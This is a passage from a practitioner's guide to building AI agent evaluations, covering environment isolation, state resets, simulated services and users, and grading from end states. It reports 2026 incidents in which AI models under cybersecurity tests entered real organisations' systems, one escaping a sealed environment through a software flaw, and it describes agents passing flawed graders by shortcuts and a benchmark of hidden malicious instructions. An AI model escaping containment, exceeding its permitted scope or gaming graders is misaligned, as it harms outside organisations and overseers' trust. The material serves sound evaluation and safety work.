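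The delay also affected A's own score. Grading recorded 50 successes in 200 trials when it ran as soon as the agent stopped, and 200 when it waited for the service.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build and improve AI agents. Its harness stops the building agent's container before starting the grading environment, because the new environment uses the same network address and a leftover background process could otherwise connect to it. But isolation on the evaluator's own machines does not cover outside services. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents in separate virtual machines that found and used material an earlier agent had left on the public site GitHub.

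Published descriptions rarely give enough detail to rule out such links. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten evaluations, including WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench. The documentation for eight clearly described how they reset the state or deliberately kept it, but only three provided full evidence that their trials were separate. For six, the documentation did not mention what happens to unfinished operations. A single reviewer made these judgements, and the private code may contain safeguards that the documentation omits.

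### Running trials in parallel

Evaluators often run many trials at once, since a single trial can take hours. If two refund trials share a database, both agents may issue a correct refund, and each grader then finds two new rows instead of one and fails its agent. Every trial needs its own database, folder, network ports and user accounts. *AGIBenchmark* avoids this problem by running its formal tests one at a time and allowing parallel work only during development. That is safe but slow, and separate environments are probably better for most evaluators.

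Even separate environments share resources such as the host's memory, the network and the model provider. The *Laguna* report notes that Terminal-Bench tasks download packages from public registries that limit how often one user can connect, and that large runs easily reach those limits. Many trials may then fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent.

Anthropic points out that such trials are not independent, although the usual ways of calculating a score's uncertainty assume that they are. Suppose an agent passes the refund task 80% of the time when the host is healthy, but in 10% of batches the host runs out of memory and every trial fails. The overall pass rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If the trials were independent, the chance that all ten in a batch failed would be 0.28¹⁰, about three in a million, but it is actually slightly over 10%. The chance that all ten pass is 9.7%, compared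 with 3.7% if they were independent. Treating one batch as ten separate pieces of evidence would therefore make an evaluator far too confident in a good or bad result.

The best remedy is to detect infrastructure failures and rerun those trials. *SWE-Residual* counts a failure only if the tests ran and returned a result, so a score of zero caused by a broken environment does not count as a failed attempt. The evaluator should write the rule for reruns before seeing any results, because deciding case by case makes it tempting to rerun only the disappointing trials. Spreading the trials over several machines and days also helps. Where trial results still depend on one another, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling that dependence or counting each group of dependent trials as one observation.

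### Resetting several applications together

Office work often involves several programs whose data have to agree. If an evaluator restores a shop's accounts but not its customer records, the accounts may contain an invoice for a customer who is no longer in the records. This problem arises on a large scale in *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses 23 real open-source business applications for work such as accounting, healthcare administration and project management. Of its 106 tasks, 99 require at least two applications.

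Each application runs in Docker containers on the evaluator's own machines. Shi and colleagues filled the databases with public or invented data, then fixed the software versions, configuration files, starting data and startup scripts. Before every trial, the harness restores the environment to its predefined state. The agents can use the applications only through a web browser and cannot directly access the databases or the graders, which limits the damage they can do to the environment.

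Trials that started from the same state still produced different results. One task, bof_155, asks the agent to handle an employee's grievance across several applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted it three times and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. In the worst trial, it earned none of the 28 points. In the middle one, it recorded the grievance, an employee transfer and a training programme, then stalled. In the best, it completed all the personnel work, entered both expenses and created three follow-up tasks, and failed only in the application that sells event tickets.

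Shi and colleagues attribute the spread to small random differences in the model's choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unhelpful approach may not have enough steps left to finish. The model's choices are the most likely explanation for a gap this large, but Shi and colleagues go slightly too far when they rule out the environment because it started from the same state each time. Even after a perfect reset, pages can load at different speeds and background jobs can finish at different moments. The spread also differs between models. On an expense-claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

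Resetting to the same state removes one source of variation between trials, but the agent's behavior can still vary. That variation is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure, so the evaluator still needs to run each task several times.

### Checking that the reset works

For the refund task, the database, the /shop folder and the tools can all go into one image, with no network and a fixed date, so that deleting the container resets everything. The evaluator should still test the reset, because one overlooked setting, such as a database folder stored on the host, would make it incomplete.

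The test is to reset the environment twice and compare the two states, with some deliberate damage in between:

1. Start a fresh environment and record its state: every row in the database, the number the next refund will get, a digest of each file in /shop, the installed packages, the running processes and the date.
2. Issue a £65 refund, delete a line from refunds.csv, create a hidden file in /shop, and start a background script that adds a line to refunds.csv every ten seconds.
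3. Reset, record the state again and compare the two records. Wait a minute and compare once more, in case the script has survived.
4. Run the reference solution in a fresh environment and grade it. Repeat this many times, resetting before each attempt.

The damage in step 2 tests whether the setup removes what an agent leaves behind. Without it, the comparison would show only that the setup gives the same result twice. The two records should match except for differences the evaluator can explain, such as the container's name. *STAGE-Claw*'s setup instructions include a related check, in which the builder verifies that the environment matches the intended starting state. A match is good evidence that the reset worked, but it isn't proof. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* compares observations and grades before and after a restore, and notes that this can miss hidden differences.

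The repeated runs in step 4 can expose some of those differences. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, runs each task's tests five times and discards tasks with inconsistent results. For its tasks on existing code, the tests for the missing feature or fix must fail before the reference solution is applied and pass afterwards, while the tests of existing behaviour must pass both times. Five runs catch frequent faults but miss many rare ones. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, all five runs will pass 59% of the time. With 50 runs, that falls to about 0.5%. The refund script uses no model and should finish in seconds, so 50 runs take little time and money. Some of them should run at the same time, with as many in parallel as in the real evaluation, because trials can collide only when they overlap.

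## Tasks that reach websites, outside services or real systems

Everything the agent can change in the refund task is inside one container. But in the shop's daily work, the agent would also look up return postage prices on a courier's website, send the refund through a payment company and email the customer. The evaluator does not control these systems, so someone has to decide what the agent will reach when it calls each one.

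### Live, copied, recorded or simulated

The agent can use the *live service*, as an employee would. The evaluator can instead run a *self-hosted copy*, a complete application with its own data on a machine the evaluator controls. The evaluator can also play back *recorded responses*. A program between the agent and the network saves the real service's reply to each request and returns it whenever an agent sends the same request. Or the evaluator can write a *simulated service*, a small program that accepts the same requests as the real one but implements only what the task needs. For example, a simulated payment service might add each refund to a table and reply "accepted" without moving any money.

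| Option | Realism | Stability over time | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Highest, including pop-ups, outages and blocks | Poor | Cheap to start, expensive to maintain | Real people, money and data |
| Self-hosted copy | High for the software, lower for the data | Good while the images and data remain available | High at the start | Low if the network is closed |
| Recorded responses | Exact for recorded requests only | Very good | Low for reading, impractical for tasks that change data | Low, though recordings can contain personal data or login details |
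| Simulated service | Depends on how much the evaluator implements | Very good | Rises with each added feature | Lowest |

Recordings work for a fixed page of prices, but they fail when an agent sends a request that wasn't recorded. If the recording contains a search for "return parcel 2kg" and the agent types "2 kg return", there is no saved reply. Returning an error penalises a reasonable search, while passing the request to the live site brings back the instability the recording was meant to remove. Recordings also cannot reflect changes the agent makes, so a recorded account page still shows the old balance after a refund.

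Zhu and colleagues recommend using frozen websites where possible for tasks that involve navigating and reading. The shop could use a saved copy of the courier's page, a simulated payment company and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. These substitutes would not show whether the agent can handle a cookie banner or an outage on the courier's real site. An evaluator who needs to test this can keep a few live tasks in a separate set and avoid comparing their scores over time.

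### When the right answer changes

Suppose the evaluator writes the postage task in March, when the courier charges £4.10, and sets the grader to accept only that figure. In June the courier raises the price to £4.45, but the task, the agent and the grader stay the same. The grader now fails an agent that reads the page correctly and passes one that relies on an old price list from its training data.

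OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, has had many such problems because its virtual machines are connected to the internet. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of its tasks rely on live web data. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend, and the grader checks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor redesigned the page, even an agent that found the right hotel would fail.

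*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the team behind the benchmark, lists other ways live sites broke tasks. Speedtest.net removed an export button that one task needed. Booking tasks expired as their dates passed. Some sites showed the agent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Others blocked connections from certain places, which can give two teams different scores on the same day if their machines are in different countries.

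Dropping broken questions is reasonable, but it changes the test. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites, and excluded those whose pages were inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence for the answer. It reports accuracy on the 420 questions that remained. A team that applies the same rule later will probably get a different set, so it also needs the list of those 420 questions.

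Some evaluations have to use the live web, such as tests of research agents on current information. The grader can then fetch the correct answer at the time of each trial, which would have solved the postage problem. To compare two agents, the evaluator should alternate their trials over the same hours and from the same location, and save every page they see. *Emergence WebVoyager* audited a live-web benchmark and concluded that ambiguous tasks and differences in how evaluators ran them hindered reproducible comparison. It presents a revised version of the benchmark with guidelines to address both problems.

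### WebArena and its corrected version

WebArena gives agents copies of websites that don't change. It has 812 tasks on six self-hosted applications, including a shop, a forum and a map. Faults in the tasks and graders still affected scores. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, made its own corrections to 71 tasks before testing. In one task, it changed the expected number of orders from 24 to 21. Such corrections may well be right, but a score on a privately corrected benchmark is hard to compare with anyone else's.

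*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out another fault, which is that WebArena keeps its state between tasks. An order an agent places in one task could therefore change the correct answer to a later question about the number of orders.

The corrected version, *WebArena Verified*, keeps the original containers but changes how success is measured. Its team audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced simple text matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or an amount. For tasks that change data, the grader checks the application's stored state. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that graders of the original kind wrongly passed some tasks, missing formatting errors and invented answers that were visible in a full record of network traffic. The corrected graders work from such records, so ServiceNow, which maintains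 the benchmark, can score old trials without running the websites.

WebArena is also easier to install than it was. In February 2026, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* announced container images up to 92% smaller, with one container for the map instead of five. But in October, *Web$hell* could run only 789 of the 812 tasks, because its team could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed. A self-hosted benchmark is reproducible only while its files are available, so evaluators should keep a private copy of everything they download.

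WebArena-Pro, released in November 2026, has 300 new tasks on 20 applications. Each application runs in a container with prepared data, and the harness resets it before every task. Kerboua and colleagues found that the two best agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each passed 62.3% of the tasks.

### OSWorld and its revisions

OSWorld's team first tried to repair its live tasks. For OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, about ten people spent roughly two months working through more than 300 reported problems. They extended booking windows from four months to at least eight, replaced heavily protected sites with similar ones, and marked the tasks most likely to change again. They also moved the benchmark's files off Google Drive, which had blocked all downloads whenever too many people requested them.

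Repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. Epoch AI found that a further 10% of the instructions had changed since that release, and that people often called every version "OSWorld". Most evaluations also leave out eight Google Drive tasks because of technical problems with Google accounts. XLANG Lab says some teams had been modifying tasks privately, sometimes to get higher scores. It now offers to run other teams' agents on its own platform and lists those results as verified.

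The next version, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), replaced most of the live sites. Its 108 tasks are much longer and use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites. Before a trial, the harness loads each site's starting state from a file. The agent uses the site through a browser, and the grader then reads the final state and any uploaded files. A browser cookie identifies each trial's data, so several trials can share a site without their changes mixing. Most of the copies have new names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly because an agent that closed a tab might otherwise open the real site.

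Self-hosting also lets the evaluator deliberately change the environment. In one purchasing task, a manager posts new budget rules while the agent is working, and every agent faces the same change. However, agents can still search the open web, where some content changes over time and they may find published answers.

OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 are separate benchmarks, and confusing them could badly misstate an agent's performance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks when the new benchmark appeared.

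### When a language model plays the customer

Some tasks depend on a person as well as on software. The shop's customer might not say which item arrived damaged until the agent asks. Hiring someone to play the customer in every trial would be slow and expensive, so tau-bench and its successors use a second language model for that role.

This *simulated user* has instructions that the agent cannot see. In one tau2-bench task, the customer is John Smith, whose phone shows "No Service". The instructions include his phone number, a direction to express mild frustration if the first fix fails, and the conditions under which he should consider the problem solved. The two models exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation, and the grader then checks the state of the phone.

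Both sides of the conversation can now vary between trials, and the choice of simulator can change the score considerably. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the simulated customer on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across all tasks, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the 114 retail tasks. Each combination had only one trial per task, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the gap of about 30 points on retail tasks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) appears less sensitive, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across simulators on one of its measures.

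A simulator's mistake can also make a competent agent fail. If the shop's simulated customer says that item 1 arrived damaged when the instructions say item 2, the agent will refund £40, as the customer asked, and fail. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced tau2-bench, reports that pairs of annotators found simulator errors serious enough to prevent success in 13 of 100 airline conversations and 6 of 50 retail ones. At the airline rate, even a perfect agent would score about 87%.

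The paper's remedy was to give the simulated customer less to invent. In the telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone and tools to operate it. When the agent asks about airplane mode, the simulated customer can call a tool that reads the setting. It made errors of any kind in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 47% in airline and 40% in retail. Serious errors fell to 6%, but that is only 3 of 50 conversations, too few to show a clear improvement over retail.

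Later checks found fewer serious errors. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports them in 4 of 194 conversations, and *AppWorld-UL* judged 4 of 312 individual replies incorrect. OSWorld 2.0 restricts its simulated user to a set of facts written for each task. Giving a simulated user tools does not help if the model fails to call them. Jain and Sandhu describe a simulated telecom customer who claimed to be turning off airplane mode without calling the tool, and another who said a picture message had gone through when the last check had failed. An agent that believed the second customer would stop before fixing the phone.

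Other mistakes make the task easier and are harder to notice in the score. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. Most often, it volunteered information before the agent asked. This hardly affected whether the agent passed, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call, so the test was no longer measuring the agent's ability to gather information. These figures are approximate because the customers were judged by a language model, which found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telecom conversations where the customer had skipped a required action.

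A simulated user that follows its instructions can still behave differently from a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tau-bench tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found demographic biases and differences in accuracy between easy and hard tasks. Simulated users are useful for comparing agents under the same conditions, but finding out how an agent will serve real customers requires testing it with people.

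The evaluator should therefore fix and report the model, prompt and settings of the simulator as well as the agent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran OSWorld 2.0 with the same qwen3.7-plus model as agent, simulated user and evaluator, so another team's agent may well have faced a different simulated user. This probably matters little in OSWorld 2.0, where only six tasks test whether the agent asks for help, but in tau-bench every task involves a customer. It also helps to check a sample of conversations for simulator errors, including conversations from tasks the agent passed.

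### Actions that cannot be undone

It is safest to give the agent no way to reach the real service, because some actions cannot be fully undone. Restoring a database does not recall an email that a customer has already read, reversing a payment may leave a fee, and a deletion from a live account may be permanent.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to test whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in their working files. The agents can send messages, make payments and deploy software, but only through simulated services, with no real credentials or outside network access. The harness recreates the files and the services' records before each run. Such records also make grading easier, because a stored email shows exactly what the agent wrote and to whom, without anyone having received it.

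Sometimes an evaluation needs the real service. A shop may want to check, for example, that its agent works with its payment company's actual system. The evaluator should then use a test account with invented customers, and many payment companies offer a test mode that moves no money. If the evaluator copied real customer records into the account, the agent could contact real people at the addresses in those records.

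The agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, should allow only what the task needs and expire soon after the trial. But limits that are too tight can prevent the errors the evaluation is meant to detect. If the key allows refunds of at most £25, the agent cannot repeat last month's mistake of refunding the whole £65 order. A limit of £100 in a test account would leave room for that mistake without risking real money.

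Network rules should block every connection except those on a short list. They need to run outside the container, so that an agent with full control of the container cannot change them.

*Teardown* is the clean-up after a trial. For the shop, it would mean cancelling pending payments, revoking the key and deleting the test orders. Teardown must wait until the grader has read the end state, and it must run even if the trial crashes. Labelling everything with the trial's number makes leftovers easier to find, and a final check should confirm that none remain.

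### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target.

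The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. One fictional company had the same name as a real website. In some runs, the model could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and the earliest incident, in January, came to light only in August. Anthropic had begun its search on 23 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. The search covered 141,006 runs but missed another set with internet access, which included the January incident. A much broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. A routine log of outside connections would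 have made the affected runs much easier to identify.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In its September assessment, it revised this view and concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

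A correct network setting would not have prevented every incident that summer. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In a separate incident at AISI, evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

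Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. By default, the test environment can connect only to the model's own service, and the access keys stay outside the environment. Before every evaluation, evaluators should verify this setup and look for weaknesses in the isolation. They should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

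The prompt must now state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims like "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured network gives the model internet access, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and can encourage the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation. During the run, an automatic monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the permitted scope. If the model goes beyond that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

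These safeguards can change scores, so results from before and after they were added may not be comparable. An evaluator should therefore report how many runs the monitor stopped. The isolation check is worth adopting for ordinary evaluations too. Before each run of the refund task, a script inside the container can try to contact an outside server that the evaluator owns. If it connects, the run should not start.

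## Checking completion from the state the agent leaves

Because the starting state is fixed and the network is closed, the evaluator knows exactly what the shop's data looked like before the agent began. To grade a trial, the evaluator records the same data at the end and checks whether the differences are correct. The grader will pass bad work if it ignores too many differences and fail good work if it ignores too few.

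### Four bad refunds

In the refund task, a correct agent refunds £25 for item 2 of order 1047 and adds the line `1047,2,25.00` to the end of refunds.csv. Suppose four trials go wrong, and every agent finishes with the message "I have refunded the damaged item and added it to the log."

One agent never called the refund tool. Another refunded £65, the price of the whole order. A third got no reply from the refund tool, called it again and refunded £25 twice. The last issued the right refund but overwrote refunds.csv with its new line instead of appending it, which deleted the record of every earlier refund.

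All four trials should fail. The table shows which of them an evaluator would catch with three different checks.

| End state | Reading the agent's message | Checking that order 1047 has a refund | Checking the exact change, and that everything else is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| £65 refunded | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| £25 refunded twice | Missed | Missed | Caught |
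| Right refund, earlier lines of the log deleted | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A reader could catch the £65 refund if the agent mentioned the amount. The agent would probably not mention the deleted lines, because it had not detected the deletion.

The middle check is tempting because it takes one database query. A sample refund grader in Anthropic's guide is only slightly stricter. It requires a refund with the status "processed" and a call to the refund tool for no more than 100. The £65 refund would meet both conditions, so someone who copied the grader would miss the mistake the shop wants to catch. Anthropic wrote the sample to illustrate kinds of grader, so it doesn't show how the company grades its own agents.

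Even a crude check of the database can be much better than reading the conversation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench and graded them in several ways. One simple rule compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the airline's or shop's policy forbade, and the rule caught all of them. A model judge that read the transcript passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what else it was given to read, and a stronger judge still passed six. In Im's example, an agent cancels a reservation when it should have refused, but the conversation ends so smoothly that the judge passes it.

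Eleven cases is a small sample, and they favor the rule because in each one the agent acted when no action was required. The refund task does require some action, so the rule would do no better there than the middle column of the table.

The check in the last column implements the task's pass condition. The grader matches the rows of the refunds table by row number to detect any changed, missing or extra row. It compares refunds.csv with its starting version plus the one correct line. For every other table and every other file in /shop, it compares the final digest with the starting one.

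The grader should not compare the new row's number or the time of the refund, because a correct agent controls neither. A programmer could easily get this exception wrong by removing both values from all the rows and then comparing the rows as sets, which is simple in most programming languages. A set holds each value only once, so two identical £25 refunds become one, and an agent that paid the customer twice passes.

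### Comparing the final database with a reference

Each task in tau-bench comes with the actions that a correct agent would take. The harness can carry out those actions on a fresh copy of the database and compare the result with the database the agent left, so nobody has to write out conditions for each task. An extra refund or a wrongly changed address makes the two databases differ, so the comparison detects side effects in the database without anyone having to predict them. The agent can also work in a different order, provided the data end up the same.

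The method assumes that only one final state is correct. Suppose the refund tool also stored a reason, and the reference action used "damaged". An agent that wrote "arrived damaged" would leave a different database and fail, although the difference wouldn't matter to the shop. A mistake in the reference actions is worse, because every agent that does the task properly fails and any agent that makes the same mistake passes.

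A database comparison alone would miss errors outside the database, such as the deleted lines in refunds.csv. It would also miss an agent that issued the right refund but told the customer to expect £65. Tau-bench also searches some of the agent's replies for required text, but Zhu and colleagues found that in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, this text appears word for word in the database. An agent could pass those tasks by copying the whole database into its reply.

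### Running tests on changed code

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so comparing files with a reference is a poor way to check changes to a program. SWE-bench runs the changed program instead. Each of its tasks comes from a real bug report, together with the fix that the project's developers accepted. The *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, check that the agent has repaired the bug. The *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after that fix, check that the agent has not broken something else. An agent passes the task only if both groups of tests pass on its version of the code.

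Suppose the shop's software reads the amount "1,250.00" as £1 because it stops at the comma. The developers fix this and add a test that "1,250.00" gives 1250. An agent fixes it differently, by deleting every character except digits and the decimal point. The new test passes. But this also removes the minus sign from negative amounts, so a correction of −£40 now adds £40 to the total. If none of the pass-to-pass tests contains a negative amount, they succeed too, and the agent passes despite introducing a worse bug than the one it fixed.

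Good work can also fail a test. While fixing the bug, the developers might also have made the software reject an empty amount with the message "no amount given", and written a test that checks for that exact text. Another programmer's version that rejects the empty amount just as reliably, but with the message "amount missing", would fail that test even though the bug report didn't specify a message.

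People checked the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including their tests, but the benchmark still has both kinds of fault. An audit by Yu and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that agents could pass 26 of its tasks (5.2%) without a correct fix, and 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another selection. Zhu and colleagues write that 24% of the top 50 places on the Verified leaderboard were wrong. A small share of faulty tasks could affect that many places because neighbouring agents were often only a few tasks apart.

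These figures date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. According to Anthropic, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. An agent that scores 80% has 100 tasks left to solve, so 26 weak tasks are now a large share of the room for agents to differ. The *Laguna* report of 2026 describes the opposite fault, in the Django task whose tests fail even with the developers' own fix. A difference of two or three points between leading agents on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which writes better fixes, although a difference of 30 points is still strong evidence.

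More tests help only if they exercise the program in new ways. KernelBench checks code for graphics processors by running it on random numbers and comparing the output with that of a correct program. Zhu and colleagues found that it varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so code that worked for only one shape or layout could pass. They estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points. The inputs must also be able to reveal an error. For example, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a test with only negative numbers cannot distinguish a correct program from one that always returns zero.

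Zhu and colleagues recommend verifying the tests by hand and measuring their quality, for instance by *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage helps find code that no test reaches, but it does not show that a test would fail if the result were wrong. In the shop's example, the existing tests might run every line of the function that reads amounts without ever giving it a minus sign.

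### Inspecting files, settings and running services

Much computer work leaves its result in a spreadsheet, a program's settings or a service that has to keep running. OSWorld has a separate checking script for each kind of result. According to Anthropic, these scripts inspect files, application settings, database contents and elements on the screen.

A grading script can misjudge an agent if it reads a settings file instead of checking which page visitors get. Suppose the task is to redirect visitors from an online shop's old returns page to a new one. If an agent edits the web server's settings file correctly but never tells the server to reload it, visitors still see the old page, but a script that reads the file passes the agent. If another agent puts a working redirect in a second settings file that the server also reads, the same script fails that agent because it checks only the first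 file.

To check a redirect, a grader should request the old page from the running server and see where the reply leads. It should then restart the server and try again, in case the agent made the change only in memory. Some desktop programs cause a similar problem because they write their settings to disk only when they close. A grader that reads the settings file while the program is open may find the old value and fail a correct trial, so it should close the program first.

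Web pages are unreliable evidence of a change. A page can display "Thank you for your order" even if the order never reached the database, so WebArena's graders also look up the order in the shop's stored data. Page layouts also change, which is the weakness of OSWorld's hotel task. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks. As a result, the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, was 28 percentage points too low.

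### Accepting several correct endings

If a task has several correct endings, it is often easiest to rule most of them out in the instruction. The refund task does this by specifying the exact form of the line in refunds.csv. But an evaluator who wants to test whether an agent can choose sensibly between options has to leave them open, and the grader must then accept each one.

Rigid graders do fail successful agents in practice. Im describes AgentRewardBench, in which experts reviewed 1,302 attempts at web tasks. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had undercounted the successes.

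*How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, a practitioner's guide by alokrm, recommends describing what is acceptable before writing any reference answer. For each task, the evaluator writes down the starting facts, the required outcome, the permitted variation, the forbidden behaviour and the evidence the grader needs. In the guide's invented example, a customer cancels one subscription. That subscription must end, all others must stay unchanged, and the agent must explain the result accurately but can use its own words. This description is easier to turn into code than a sample answer because it separates the requirements from the sample's incidental details.

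If a task has only a few correct final states, the grader can list them all. Each entry should describe the complete state, because checking each field separately can let a wrong combination pass. Suppose the shop lets the agent either refund a card or give store credit, and the log has to record which it chose. A grader that accepts "card" or "credit" in the database, and separately accepts either word in the log, passes an agent that refunds the card but logs a credit. A grader that compares the database and log together against each listed state rejects that combination.

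When a task has many acceptable end states, it is better to write conditions, as in the refund task. The evaluator then has to decide which values the grader should ignore, and can find most of them with two tests. The first is to run the reference solution twice from the same starting state and compare the end states. Values that differ, such as times and automatically generated codes, cannot be part of the pass condition. The second is to leave the environment running without an agent for as long as a typical trial lasts and see what changes. A web application might update a "last active" time or write to its own log.

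The list of ignored values should name individual columns and files. If an evaluator ignores the whole table of customer notes because one column holds a timestamp, the grader will no longer detect when an agent deletes a note.

A grader that accepts any written reply containing the correct answer will also pass a reply that lists every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in WebArena, where it and an unvalidated model judge together raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Requiring a single answer in a fixed field avoids the problem, and the grader can still accept several spellings of that answer.

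### Testing the grader before the agents

A grader is a program, usually a new one, and it will have bugs. Since the evaluator decides what counts as correct, they can test the grader without running an agent by submitting work whose correct verdict is already known. Steunebrink (2026) notes in *How to Create a Benchmark* that audits frequently find brittle or incomplete graders, and includes these control submissions in a method for building agent benchmarks.

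At a minimum, the reference solution must pass, while an empty attempt and a plausible shortcut must fail. For the refund task, the full procedure might be:

1. Run the reference script in a fresh environment. It must pass.
2. Ask a colleague who has not seen the grader to complete the task by hand. Perhaps they write the line in the log before issuing the refund, or leave a temporary file outside /shop. They must pass too.
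3. Submit an untouched environment. It must fail.
4. Submit each of the four bad refunds. They must all fail, and the evaluator should confirm that each fails on the expected check. If the grader crashes on every submission and records the crash as a failure, it will seem to reject bad work perfectly.
5. Switch off one part of the grader at a time and repeat step 4. At least one bad submission should now pass. If none does, nothing in the test shows that this part works.
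6. Write a short script that takes the easiest route to the right-looking result, and submit that.

None of this needs a model, so the evaluator can repeat it whenever someone changes the grader.

Step 5 would show, for example, that the four bad refunds don't test whether the grader catches unwanted changes elsewhere in the database, because none of them makes any. The evaluator therefore needs a fifth submission that makes the correct refund but also alters a customer's address.

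Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes an automated version of this procedure. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a working program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Another agent wrote the tests. The benchmark's developers kept a generated test only if it passed on the original program and failed on a dummy program. This check takes little effort and removes tests that either no program or any program could pass. But a dummy is very easy to reject, so a plausible shortcut would be a harder test for the grader. For example, a test that only checks whether a program prints some number would reject a dummy that prints nothing, but pass an agent's program that prints the wrong number.

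Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) in November 2026. The guide recommends starting from existing tasks and tools so that builders can focus on domain expertise and validation. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes the guide's worked example, which adapts a Terminal-Bench task for a physics laboratory.

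The laboratory measures how graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, scatters laser light, which produces a spectrum with several peaks. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak and report a ratio that indicates how many defects the sample has. The guide's team wrote a script that skipped the fitting and read off the heights of the peaks instead. It produced the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the team added checks on the fitted values of each peak.

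The shortcut found the ratio the laboratory wants, which is an argument for accepting it, but the eight spectra were synthetic. The script would probably do worse on real measurements, where noise and overlapping peaks often make the highest point of a peak a poor estimate of its true height. An agent that passed by this method would have given the laboratory false confidence. Checking the fitted peaks also adds no hidden requirement, because the instruction asked for them.

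The example also shows why a grader should record which check failed. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 trials, but it left no results file in 11 of them and fitted the peaks wrongly in only two. If the grader had recorded only "fail", the laboratory might have concluded that the model was bad at fitting curves. The set is small, with three trials per task, so these numbers reflect a development exercise more than the model.

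In the refund task, extra checks on the end state cannot stop every shortcut. A script that never reads the customer's message and always refunds the cheaper item will still pass on order 1047, because it refunds item 2 for £25, writes the correct line and leaves the correct end state. The evaluator needs another version of the task, in which the £40 item arrived damaged, to expose the script. An evaluator who writes this shortcut in step 6 will find the problem before an agent exploits it.

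### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

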